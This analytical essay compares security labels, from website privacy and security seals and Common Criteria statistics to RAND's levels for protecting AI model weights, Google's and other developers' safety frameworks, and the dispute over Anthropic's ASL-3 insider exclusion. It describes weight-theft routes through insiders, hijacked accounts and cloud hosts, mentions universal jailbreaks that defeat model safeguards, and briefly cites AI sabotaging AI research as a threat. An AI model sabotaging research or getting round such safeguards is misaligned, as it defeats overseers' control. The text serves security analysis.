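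Edelman measured the trustworthiness of about half a million popular websites using data from SiteAdvisor, and compared the results with the member lists of two privacy seals, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine. SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat, ran automated checks on websites. Its software entered a different e-mail address in each web form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and looked for spyware.

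| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites certified by TRUSTe were more than twice as likely as other sites to be untrustworthy. One of them, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts, and a single address entered there received 485 e-mails a week. The pattern held when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type. It was weaker but still present when he looked only at sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail an automated check.

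TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, replying that on average 12 per cent of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change something before it received the seal. Both statements may be true, but they don't answer the objection. A certifier can turn away 12 per cent of applicants and still certify sites that are worse on average than the web at large, if the applicants were bad enough to begin with.

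TRUSTe could have defended itself better by pointing out that its seal was about privacy policies. Edelman's own comparison of the rules shows that TRUSTe did not restrict software downloads or the volume of e-mail, so a site could follow TRUSTe's rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's. Edelman justified his measure by arguing that users treat such seals as general signs of good conduct. His result is therefore strong evidence against relying on the seal in that way, but weaker evidence that TRUSTe misapplied its own rules.

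His evidence on enforcement is more direct. TRUSTe had revoked two certifications in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

BBBOnLine checked applicants more closely, and Edelman considered its seal mildly informative, but the numbers are too small to be sure. At the rate for other sites, about seven of its 287 members would have been untrustworthy, and he found three. Among sites with forms or downloads, his estimate for BBBOnLine was negative, though not statistically significant.

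Edelman also expected TRUSTe's members to become less trustworthy, since a certifier needs reputable members at the start and can rely on their reputation later. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by his measure, compared with 3.4 per cent of 1,554 members in January 2006. He had no ratings from the early years, so he assumed that a site that was untrustworthy in 2006 had always been untrustworthy.

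### Security seals put to the test

TRUSTe's rules barely covered security, but other companies sell security seals. They scan a customer's website for known kinds of flaws and malicious software, and let the customer display a logo. Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues studied ten providers in *Clubbing Seals* (2014), whose seals cost between $84 and $2,388 a year, and found 8,302 websites that used them.

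Van Goethem and colleagues matched 2,238 sites that had seals with sites of the same category and similar popularity that did not, and looked for nine signs of good or bad security practice. They could not find two of the signs on any site. Of the other seven, four showed no significant difference, sites without seals did better on two, and sites with seals did better on one. The largest gap was for a setting that stops malicious scripts from reading a site's login cookies, which 42 per cent of sites with seals used and 30 per cent of the others. They concluded that there was no systematic difference, which seems fair. Such signs are only indirect evidence of security, since a site can use every recommended setting and still have a serious flaw in its checkout.

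They therefore also asked 1,000 sealed sites for permission to try to break in. They spent up to a working day on each of the nine that agreed, and found severe vulnerabilities in seven. Three of the four shops among them let customers choose the price they paid. At another certified shop, they found a flaw before they started testing, when the apostrophe in "don't" caused a database error in a contact form.

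Nine volunteers out of 1,000 are not a representative sample, and the team did not attack any sites without seals for comparison. In its last experiment, the team avoided the sampling problem by building an online shop with 12 planted vulnerabilities and signing it up with eight of the providers. The best provider found five of the 11 vulnerabilities that applied to its service, and two providers found none. Three commercial scanning programs did only slightly better, finding five or six, so the poor results were partly due to the limits of automated scanning at the time. But a customer who saw the seal probably would not have guessed that a scan could miss more than half of the known flaws.

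Some seals could also help attackers. If a site failed a scan and did not fix the problem in time, seven of the ten providers made the seal invisible. An ordinary visitor could not tell that site from one that had never bought a seal, but an attacker who checked the same sites every day would notice that the seal had disappeared. Over two months, the team saw seals appear or disappear on 333 sites, each of which might have had a flaw worth looking for.

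### Common Criteria levels and known vulnerabilities

The results for website seals don't apply to Common Criteria, because its evaluators do far more than run a scan. Janovsky and colleagues studied Common Criteria statistically. Their software, which also produced the record of the Windows 2000 evaluation, collected 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates, then matched product names and versions with entries in NIST's National Vulnerability Database.

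The software found at least one known vulnerability for 362 certified products, about 7 per cent of the total. That is a minimum, because the software could match only 13 per cent of certificates to a product name in the vulnerability database. The researchers checked a sample of the matches by hand and found that 89 per cent were correct. They excluded smart cards from the analysis because that industry rarely reports flaws to the database.

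They then asked whether products with more demanding evaluations had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities while their certificates were valid. They used rank correlations, where 0 means no relationship and -1 means that a higher grade always goes with a lower count or severity.

| Grade | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| EAL | -0.02 | -0.28 |
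| Vulnerability search (AVA_VAN) | -0.08 | -0.34 |
| Test coverage (ATE_COV) | -0.03 | -0.33 |
| Version control (ALC_CMC) | -0.08 | -0.35 |
| Flaw remediation (ALC_FLR) | 0.06 | 0.14 |

A buyer who chooses a higher EAL to get fewer published flaws should therefore expect almost no benefit. Higher EALs are more closely associated with less severe flaws. Janovsky and colleagues call this correlation of -0.28 strong, but it means that the EAL accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in severity rankings. The grade for vulnerability search was a slightly better predictor than the EAL, which mildly supports the EU's decision to base its new label on that grade.

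Flaw remediation, the addition that the plus sign on Microsoft's Windows certificates stands for, was not associated with better results on either measure. It may still be useful, because companies with good procedures for handling flaws may also be more willing to publish them, which would raise their numbers.

The whole analysis has the same difficulty, because the database records only flaws that somebody found and reported, and researchers look hardest at widely used products. An obscure device with no entries may be secure, or nobody may have tried to break it. Vendors also tend to seek different levels for different kinds of product, so a correlation across all products partly reflects differences between kinds, such as operating systems and printers. And many of the recorded flaws may lie outside the Security Target, as the exploited flaw in Check Point's remote-access VPN did.

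The study also includes no uncertified products. Janovsky and colleagues found that certified products had much the same kinds of weakness as open-source software, with memory errors and poor input checking among the most common. This compares the types of flaw, not how many there were, so it can't show whether certification reduces them. The study's software collects FIPS 140 certificates too, but this analysis covers only Common Criteria. For FIPS 140, Janovsky and colleagues cite earlier researchers who read the modules' security policies by hand and found critically flawed random number generators.

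Vendors can release small changes to a certified product as "maintenance updates" without a new evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 such updates for products with known vulnerabilities, and their findings from this reading may be the most useful for a buyer. One vendor left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual to tell customers to keep it switched off. Another update fixed three flaws that were already public when the product was certified three years earlier. Several vendors argued that a flaw was outside the evaluated part of the product, but gave their reasons in a report that outsiders cannot see.

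### Flaws in certified chips

The failures people cite most often against certification come from the smart cards and security chips that the statistics leave out. In 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in how Infineon chips generated RSA keys. An attacker could work out the private key, which should never leave the chip, from the public key. TPM-FAIL, from 2019, affected chips that store keys in many computers. An attacker could recover the signing key by timing how long a chip took to sign data. Some of the vulnerable chips came from STMicroelectronics and had Common Criteria certificates.

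In the 2024 EUCLEAK attack, Thomas Roche of the French firm NinjaLab showed that someone who opened a YubiKey 5, a popular login device, could extract a key by measuring the electromagnetic signals from its Infineon chip. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 high-level certification evaluations.

These cases are embarrassing because the flaws were in the function the chips exist to perform, so the vendor can't answer that they were outside the boundary. The number 80 is less damning than it sounds, because evaluators of a card that contains a certified chip usually rely on the chip's earlier evaluation instead of repeating it. A mistake in a shared library can therefore affect dozens of certificates without dozens of laboratories having looked for it.

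ROCA shows how this sharing affects customers. According to Janovsky and colleagues, an affected provider in Austria warned EU governments in June 2017. The warning named two card products and the company that had assembled them, but not Infineon. Estonia, whose identity cards used a vulnerable chip, did not realise that it was affected until September, shortly before an election in which people could vote online with those cards. Janovsky and colleagues traced the certificates of the two named products to two Infineon chips, and from those chips to more than a hundred other certificates. Estonia's card was not among them, because it used a different certified chip with the same faulty library.

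Still, a few serious flaws in certified products don't show that certification is useless. Even the most demanding vulnerability search can't prove that no attack exists. Certified chips also protect passports and bank cards, so researchers are drawn to them and their failures attract attention. The flaws that laboratories find during an evaluation usually stay confidential, and the vendor fixes them before the product goes on sale. If evaluators removed nine flaws in ten, the public would see only the one that remained in the certified product.

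For a fair comparison, researchers would need to study similar products with and without certificates and look equally hard for flaws in both. For certified products, they should count only flaws in the certified version and separate those inside the evaluated boundary from the rest. They would also have to account for which companies apply. Careful companies may be more willing to submit to an evaluation, which would make certification look better than it is, while the dubious websites in Edelman's study had the opposite effect. The best evidence might come from the laboratories, if they published how many exploitable flaws they found and how many the vendor then fixed. If a laboratory regularly found none, either its customers' products were unusually secure or its testing was not thorough.

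### Who pays and who gets blamed

Laboratories have little reason to publish such figures, because their customers are the vendors. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) explains that Common Criteria laboratories are private companies that check evidence the vendor produces. A strict laboratory may lose business because vendors can go elsewhere, as Shapiro complained.

Edelman saw the same problem with website seals. A certifier earns a fee only when it approves a site, and a seller choosing between two seals that customers trust equally will normally take the one that is easier to get. BBBOnLine's stricter checks left it with a backlog, and it had issued only 631 privacy certificates when it closed the programme to new applicants. TRUSTe had several times as many members as BBBOnLine in Edelman's data.

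Under Common Criteria, a national body can refuse the certificate, a safeguard the website seals lacked. This must limit how lenient a laboratory can be, but it doesn't stop a vendor from writing a narrow Security Target.

Edelman suggests that sellers keep paying for labels that tell users nothing because some users are slow to learn to ignore them and others never do. A shop can measure a seal's effect on sales by showing it to some visitors and not to others. Most of the seal providers that Van Goethem and colleagues studied relied on testimonials, in which their customers reported sales increases of 5 to 20 per cent. A seal that raises sales can be worth its price to the shop even if the scan behind it finds nothing.

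A professional buyer may have a further reason not to look closely. If a tender requires "EAL4+" or a FIPS certificate, an officer who buys a suitably certified product has followed the rules. If attackers later get in through a part that nobody examined, the officer can produce the certificate. A colleague who chose an uncertified product because it suited the organisation better would find that decision much harder to defend. This is an inference from how purchasing rules work, and none of these studies measured it. It would explain why people who know a label's limits can still demand it.

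Reading the Security Target can even make the careful officer's position worse, because an officer who has read that remote access was excluded can no longer claim ignorance. Purchasing departments could reverse this by requiring the officer to record whether the certificate covers each function the organisation needs, so that only an officer who had checked would be safe from blame.

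## What AI developers mean by "aligned with" a RAND security level

Buyers can trace "EAL4+" or "FIPS 140-3 validated" to a certificate. For AI model weights, the nearest thing to a label is often a sentence in the developer's own safety policy about the protection it intends to apply as its models become more capable. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, compares twelve such policies and reports that eleven included measures for securing weights. Google's policy takes its scale from RAND, so it is the best example of what "aligned with" a RAND level means.

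### Five levels and five classes of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines each security level by the attackers that a system at that level could probably stop from stealing the weights.

| Level | What the system should stop | Who might attempt it |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups that make only a moderate effort |
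| SL3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level attackers | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The same states, in the handful of operations they care about most |

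These definitions are weaker than they first appear in the table. RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attacks, but doesn't put a probability on "likely". For SL5, the wording weakens to "could plausibly be claimed to thwart", and in 2024 RAND considered that level not yet achievable.

Each level's security goal is to withstand a particular class of attacker. RAND also wrote a security benchmark for each level, a list of the measures it estimated to be the minimum for reaching that goal. To build the benchmarks, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff to an armed break-in, and experts scored how feasible each was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. RAND put a defence against a particular attack in the benchmark for the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on that attack. Eight of the attacks were probably feasible only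 for state-level attackers, so a developer that aims no higher than SL3 can leave them aside. RAND then revised the benchmarks with the experts over several rounds.

At SL2, for example, the developer keeps weights only on servers and has outsiders review its security. At SL3 it adds strict controls on who can use the weights, such as approval by more than one person, and software that makes the weights hard to copy. It also hires an elite outside team to attack the system. The SL3 benchmark includes NIST SP 800-171, the source of the 110 requirements that defence contractors must meet, with CMMC Level 3 expected to follow. The number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

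RAND warned that the benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and should inform a security team's decisions without replacing them. Its experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but had deeper disagreements about what SL4 and SL5 require. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A developer could therefore implement everything on the SL4 list, and some experts might still doubt that it had reached the SL4 goal.

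Even so, RAND intended developers to use the lists. It wrote that they help an organisation see whether it consistently falls short of what experts expect at a given security level, or reaches the same goal by slightly different means.

### Google's framework and the six questions

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, published 17 April 2026) lists "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm if nobody took precautions. It recommends a security level for the model's weights at each one.

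| What the model can do | Recommended security level |
|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | 2+ |
| Help substantially with high-impact cyberattacks | 2+ |
| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | 2+ |
| Substantially accelerate AI development | 3 |
| Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at similar cost | 4, which the whole field would have to adopt |

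Google explains in a footnote that "security level N" means controls "at a level generally aligned with" RAND's level N, and that the alignment is with RAND's goals and principles, not its benchmarks. Readers can therefore infer from "security level 3" that Google has in mind security of roughly the strength needed against crime syndicates and insiders. They can't infer that two people must approve access to the weights, or that Google has adopted any other measure on RAND's SL3 list. The word "generally" also allows Google to depart from RAND's goals, by an amount it does not specify.

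Google justifies leaving out the benchmarks by quoting RAND's warning that they are not a compliance regime. The quotation is accurate, but it only partly supports Google's use of it. RAND was telling security teams to use judgement when they apply the lists, and a developer can do that and still say which of the listed measures it uses and where it has chosen something else.

The six questions that a complete security statement answers show how much the framework leaves open.

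| Question | Google's framework |
|---|---|
| Object and version | Any frontier model that reaches a listed capability; no model named |
| Boundary | The weights, against theft and unauthorised changes; no list of the systems that hold them |
| Requirements and attacker | RAND's goals without its measures |
| Depth | Penetration tests and "other kinds of assessments" of Google's infrastructure |
| Examiner | Google, with outside experts as needed |
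| Result and term | No result; Google reviews the framework at least once a year |

Most of these gaps are unsurprising in a policy, which describes what a company will do with future models, unlike an auditor's report on one model. The boundary matters more, because a developer's weights may be in several places at once, and an attacker can steal a poorly protected copy even if the others are well protected. RAND considered five settings, including research, public access over the internet and installations run by another organisation.

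Google also applies RAND's levels to unauthorised modification of weights, whereas RAND looked only at theft and copying. For the two capabilities that concern AI research, Google concedes that RAND did not design its levels for this purpose, but calls them the most useful reference available. That choice is reasonable, and Google deserves credit for disclosing the limitation, but a reader who looks up "SL3" in RAND's report will find nothing about how hard it should be to tamper with a model.

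Google's public web page about the framework does not claim that the company meets any security level, but it does describe the framework as protocols that "ensure" Google DeepMind's most advanced models remain reliable. The framework itself makes the more modest claim that it "aims to address" severe risks.

### Security that Google judges adequate

When a model reaches one of the listed capabilities, Google DeepMind has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The security condition is met if the protection of the weights reaches the recommended level "or we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". Google says security might be adequate, for example, if existing measures match or exceed those protecting other models with similar capabilities, or if the benefits of releasing the weights to everyone outweigh the risks.

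The argument behind the second branch is sensible. If a thief can get an equally capable model from a company with weaker security, or download one for free, stronger protection at Google prevents little harm. Google also says that its recommendations will be effective only if the whole field follows them.

But under the second branch, a model can reach a capability threshold without getting the security level recommended for it. Suppose Google announces that a new model has reached the cyberattack threshold and that the company has accepted the remaining risk under its framework. A customer who looks at the table of recommendations will conclude that "Security Level 2+" protects the weights, but Google may have decided that its existing security was adequate, which the framework allows. The CMMC rule handles a similar situation better because it gives a contractor that still has gaps a status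 with the word "Conditional" in it. Google's framework has no separate label for a model accepted through the second branch.

Comparison with other companies could also lower standards. If several developers had such a clause, each could cite the others' security as the reason its own was sufficient. The wording creates this risk, but there is no evidence that any developer has used it that way.

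### How far "Security Level 2+" goes beyond level 2

According to METR, version 3.0 of the framework recommended plain level 2 for the capabilities that now have 2+. Google describes 2+ as RAND's SL2 with additional measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. RAND left insiders out of SL2, although it considered them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

RAND defines SL3 by protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals, so "2+" might seem equivalent to SL3. Google's examples of the additional measures allow a rough comparison.

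| Google's example | Closest measure in RAND's benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Dedicated teams for insider risk | Insider threat programme (SL3) |
| Background checks and identity verification for staff with sensitive access | Probably part of an insider threat programme (SL3) |
| Checks of training data for signs of tampering | None; RAND excluded this kind of attack |
| Untrusted inputs processed only in isolated environments | No close match |
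| Tests that simulate well-resourced attackers | Advanced red-teaming (SL3) |
| Active search for intruders, with a response team on duty day and night | Staff constantly available (SL2); frequent checks for compromise (SL3) |

About half of Google's examples belong at SL3. However, the examples include none of the three measures that RAND singled out as most important against insiders: limiting how many people can access the weights, using interfaces that resist copying, and building overlapping layers of defence. Google mentions measures against "unilateral access" and data exfiltration only at its own level 3.

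The difference would matter if an engineer with legitimate access decided to sell the weights. A good insider-risk team might notice warning signs and stop the theft. Under RAND's SL3 measures, the engineer would also need a colleague's approval and would have to get the weights past software built to prevent copying. Judging by the examples, 2+ partly meets SL3 on detecting insiders and testing defences, but not on restricting what an insider can do.

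Even this is uncertain, because Google introduces the measures with the words "may include, for example". Google may do much more than it lists, or it may omit some of the items. The framework also lists background checks among the "baseline controls" that already limit misuse by insiders, so at least one of the additional measures may not be new.

The plus also fits awkwardly with the footnote, because Google defines its numbered levels by goals but the plus by measures. Judged by goals, 2+ is close to SL3 if it would probably stop insiders and well-resourced criminals. If it would not, the plus means that Google makes some effort against attackers who may still succeed. Google's phrase "designed to address risks from" these attackers is compatible with both readings. Google goes further in the list of changes at the end of the framework, where it says that the new level is there "to protect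 against non-state actors and insider threats", which is very nearly RAND's goal for SL3.

An intermediate level could make sense. RAND describes its classes of attacker as thresholds on a continuum, and it grouped different kinds of attacker in SL3 because defending against each costs about the same. A developer could be well protected against a lone employee but poorly protected against a crime syndicate. It would need to specify which, because "2+" could equally describe the reverse.

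On the certificate for Check Point's R82 firewall, the plus sign in "EAL4+" stands for two components with published definitions, and a laboratory checked both. Readers can't look up the meaning of Google's plus in the same way. Google's wording is more informative than a bare "EAL4+" in one respect, because it names the kinds of attacker Google has in mind. The plus on Microsoft's Windows certificates, by contrast, concerned only the handling of reported flaws.

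Google's reasons for choosing 2+ are also easy to miss. For biological and similar weapons, it argues that the people a stolen model would help most are unlikely to be capable of an SL3-class theft. For cyberattacks, it acknowledges that well-resourced states might want the model, but thinks that automated defences and social adaptation would limit the harm and that higher security would sacrifice too much innovation. Google has thus accepted that, for cyber capabilities, 2+ might not stop whoever is most likely to try to steal the model, though someone who sees "2+" beside any dangerous capability may assume that it would.

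### The case for goals without a list

Google has a good argument for committing to goals. A goal such as "stop a crime syndicate" means much the same as it did in 2024, while lists of measures go out of date. In 2024 RAND put confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is using it, at SL4 and described it as not yet ready for production. By December 2025 METR was quoting Amazon's statement that its machines for AI training provided such properties "natively across the fleet". RAND's SL3 list refers to CMMC Level 3, a status that the US defense department told its contracting officers to stop requiring in July 2026. The underlying security measures still exist, but a company can no longer count on that scheme's timetable.

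RAND's own statements further support this view. It expected its benchmarks to need correction and thought its advice on AI-specific defences would change rapidly. It also cautioned that an overly prescriptive framework can distract an organisation from its particular weaknesses. Developers also have a reason to be discreet, since describing a model's defences in detail could help someone plan a theft. Under the SL4 benchmark, developers should designate details of their weight security systems as sensitive.

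These are good reasons not to promise a permanent list, but weaker reasons not to publish a dated account of what is in place, since a list can have version numbers, as Google's framework does. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for the hardest level. It is the first revision of a standard that is intended to be updateable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes another project to write an SL5 standard, with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI laboratories. No such standard has been proven to stop a determined state. But if specialists can write down measures for SL5, where RAND's experts disagreed most, a developer should be able to write them down for SL2, where they largely agreed.

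A security goal also needs a test of whether it has been met. The test doesn't have to be a fixed list of defences. In Common Criteria's vulnerability searches, a product must withstand attacks of a set strength, but the vendor can choose how to defend it. RAND's scheme has no such pass mark. Its feasibility scores estimate how an attack would fare against an average technology company with SL1 security, so they don't measure how well Google or any other company is defended, though they may look like a pass mark.

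The absence of a known theft is also weak evidence of security. RAND noted that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, and the security officials it interviewed said the public never learns of the vast majority of attacks by the best-resourced states.

### How other developers word it

The table below shows how five developers describe their protection of weights in their own terms. The descriptions come from passages that METR collected in December 2025, except the row for Google, which is from April 2026. A dash means the passages contain no such statement.

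| Developer | Recommendation | Plan | Self-assessment | Verified result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Level 2+, 3 or 4, depending on capability | Reach that level, or judge other security adequate | Security "may commonly exceed" the recommended levels | – |
| OpenAI | – | Six areas of practice required for models with "High" capability | – | – |
| xAI | – | – | Security "sufficient to prevent" theft by "a motivated non-state actor" | – |
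| Meta | – | Access limited to a core team or, at the highest risk, a few experts | – | – |
| Microsoft | – | For high-risk models, protection against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats" | – | – |
| Amazon | – | Further security measures once a model reaches a critical threshold | Isolated networks, encrypted model data, hardware tokens for staff | FIPS 140-2 Level 3 for its key management service, by Amazon's account |

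The table covers only safety frameworks. Developers also describe their security in system cards, on trust pages and to investors, and those claims may be stronger or weaker.

None of the statements in the table is a verified claim that a developer's weights are safe from a given attacker. Amazon's comes closest, but it concerns only one component, the service that manages encryption keys. A FIPS certificate is useful evidence about that service, but it does not cover the engineers who are allowed to use the keys or the software that decrypts the weights. Since FIPS 140-2 certificates are now historical, a buyer would also need the certificate number to check the service's current validation status. Amazon also mentions confidential computing, which is on RAND's list of SL4 measures, but this does not show that Amazon meets SL4, which also requires every control from the three levels below.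 As RAND points out, strength against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere.

In August 2025, xAI made the boldest claim, writing in its *Risk Management Framework* (2025) that it "has implemented" security standards sufficient to prevent a motivated non-state attacker from stealing its critical model information. The claim is about the present and isn't qualified by "likely" or "most". Non-state attackers include crime syndicates and, on a literal reading, disgruntled employees, which would make the claim stronger than RAND's definition of SL3. xAI replaced the document in December with its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), and then with its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), effective from 30 June. Anyone quoting the August claim as xAI's current position would need to check the latest version first.

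Microsoft's plan is close to RAND's SL3 but doesn't cite the number. It lists almost the same attackers, and it explains defence in depth as "multiple layers of security controls that provide redundancy in case some controls fail", a phrase that also appears in RAND's report. Leaving out the number helps readers because they learn which attackers Microsoft has in mind without consulting another document. Microsoft says that security practices for models at critical risk need further work and investment.

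Meta's wording is odder because it qualifies its plan only for the models with greater stakes. For high-risk models, it plans protections "to prevent hacking or exfiltration". For critical-risk models, it adds "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The qualification is probably realistic, since no company can promise to stop every state attacker. But it lets Meta limit protection of its most dangerous models because of cost, and Meta does not say what cost would be too high.

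In the passages METR quotes, OpenAI requires threat modelling, defence in depth, access management and other practices for models with "High" capability, but doesn't say which attackers these practices should stop. Google does the opposite, setting a goal without listing measures. Anthropic went further than any of the plans in the table when it announced in May 2025 that it had met its ASL-3 Security Standard, though that is Anthropic's own standard, not RAND's SL3.

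Level numbers can mislead buyers even when a developer doesn't mention RAND. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has four security levels of its own. At its level 2, a malicious organisation, which could be state-sponsored, should be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. RAND's SL2 covers only opportunistic attacks, so G42's level 2 is nominally far more demanding. A buyer can't compare "level 2" at G42 with "level 2" at Google by number because the two companies use different scales, just as FIPS 140 levels and EALs are different scales.

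### How commentators restate the levels

Summaries by third parties can present a recommendation as a commitment. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a staff member at the research organisation GovAI, says at the top that Google "commits to a higher security standard for misuse risks". Google itself uses the word "recommend", and when it introduced the levels in February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) called them "Security Level recommendations". The post's wording is partly defensible because reaching the recommended level is one of the two ways to satisfy Google's security condition, but that line omits the other way. Further down, the post is careful and critical, pointing out that the framework relies on Google's internal judgement and that external accountability is limited.

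*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on AI companies' security, goes further and calls the security of frontier AI companies "broadly equivalent" to RAND's SL3, which it describes as a standard. This estimate puts companies with different staff, buildings and suppliers at a single level, though it may be fair for the industry as a whole. RAND itself called it a "challenging and even controversial task" to judge which real systems conform to its requirements. If a developer's sales team quoted the estimate, a customer could easily mistake it for the result of an assessment.

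RAND's later work could be misread in the same way. In a follow-up report on protecting the ideas behind AI models, RAND says that the measures at lower levels resemble good industry practice, which most frontier developers "might already be implementing". Dropping "might" would turn this into a finding that most developers have reached the lower levels. The follow-up also has its own five "insight security levels", so readers could assume that "level 3" in a headline refers to the protection of a company's weights when it refers to the protection of its research ideas.

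Security incidents can also be misread. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. RAND's levels concern only the theft of weights, and people can use a model without copying its weights. The incident is a reason to ask how Anthropic controls its contractors' access, but it does not by itself show which RAND level the company's weight security had reached.

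## Anthropic's ASL-3 claim and the dispute over whom it covers

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it was protecting the model under its own AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. Unlike most developers' statements about their weights, this one described protections already in place, so critics could ask whether it was true. The answer depends largely on who counts as an "insider".

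### What Anthropic promised

ASL-3 consists of a Deployment Standard, which addresses misuse of the model through its ordinary interface, and a Security Standard, which addresses attempts to steal the weights. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company's voluntary safety policy at the time, the Security Standard required measures that make Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

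*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic's report accompanying the launch, reprints the standard in full. The standard covers hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, as well as about ten non-state groups that have a state's resources or backing and can build new attacks from previously unknown flaws.

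A footnote to the words "internal employees" considerably narrows that item. Anthropic promises robust controls against "basic" insiders, who have no access to "systems that process model weights". It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it for a limited time. The names are misleading because the two groups differ in access, not skill, so a skilled hacker who works in sales and has no such access counts as a basic insider.

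### The footnote of 14 May

Anthropic adopted this exclusion on 14 May 2025, eight days before it announced ASL-3. Until then, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The change therefore took an engineer who planned to sell the weights to a criminal gang out of scope. Anthropic (2026) describes it on its page of policy updates as "a minor revision, amending a footnote".

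Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) reprints the changelog in which the company gave its reasons. One threat behind ASL-3 is that people with a basic scientific education might use a model to make weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic argued that this danger comes from large numbers of users reaching an unguarded model. It thought this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. In its view, the relatively few employees who could steal the weights did not change the risk significantly. The other threat was AI that automates AI research, for which Anthropic worried mainly about sabotage by the AI system itself.

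This is a reasonable argument about where to spend effort. Having few potential thieves makes a theft less likely, but a single thief who posts the weights online gives everyone a model without safeguards.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a different problem. A commenter quoted him under a later post by Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong. Greenblatt doubted that Anthropic could be "highly protected" even against organised cybercrime if the exception covered a large share of its technical staff, because "hacking an insider and using their access is typical". The standard is meant to protect against criminal gangs, but a gang's easiest way in may be to take over the account of an employee the standard excludes, without recruiting anyone.

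The controls Anthropic described are its best answer to Greenblatt's worry. An employee who needs the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. A stolen account alone is therefore not enough. These controls also hinder "sophisticated" insiders, although Anthropic puts them out of scope and does not claim the defence against them is sufficient. Whether Greenblatt's worry is justified depends on how many people can request access and how well the approvals work, and the launch report gives no figures for either.

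The timing of the change is harder to defend. Anthropic may have changed the footnote because it had come to see the old wording as too strict, or because it found it could not meet that wording before the launch. Its published reasons are consistent with either explanation.

### The evidence behind the announcement

Anthropic reported more than 100 new security controls and said that 5.2 per cent of its employees worked in security or related roles. The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which gives the security team time to notice a theft. Anthropic does not give the size of the weights, but if they took up one terabyte, a thief would need about 28 hours to send them out at 10 megabytes a second, and more than eleven days at one megabyte a second. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected to tighten them.

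Outside auditors had examined the initial design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested improvements. Anthropic also listed certificates such as ISO 27001, a general standard for managing information security. The report does not cite any outside finding that the company was "highly protected" against the attackers on its list. For the deployment half, Anthropic wrote that it believed its measures met the required robustness test. For security, it matched its measures to the standard's criteria one by one but made no equally direct statement.

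It did warn that its first implementation "will almost certainly not be perfect". The summary at the front describes the measures less carefully, as protecting weights "against non-state threat actors". That phrase covers disgruntled engineers and the ten or so excluded groups, so it overstates the claim by the test of the six questions. The section on attackers gives the correct list.

### Habryka's argument

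Amazon and Google host Claude for their cloud customers, and in November 2025 Anthropic announced that Microsoft would too. Habryka then published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. He had sent Anthropic a version of it a month or two earlier.

1. The standard covers corporate espionage teams, and Anthropic made no exception for teams at the companies that host its models.
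2. These companies offer Claude in many regions, so the weights are probably in many of their ordinary data centres.
3. If a senior executive backed a theft, the company's own team could get at the machines, for instance by altering access logs or redirecting a new copy of the model to another server.
4. A competent team with unlimited physical access to a running machine could extract the weights.
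5. Anthropic was therefore probably in violation of its policy.

If he is right about the third and fourth steps, some of Anthropic's best controls don't help, because someone who can open the server doesn't need to send a terabyte through a slow network connection or ask a second Anthropic employee for approval.

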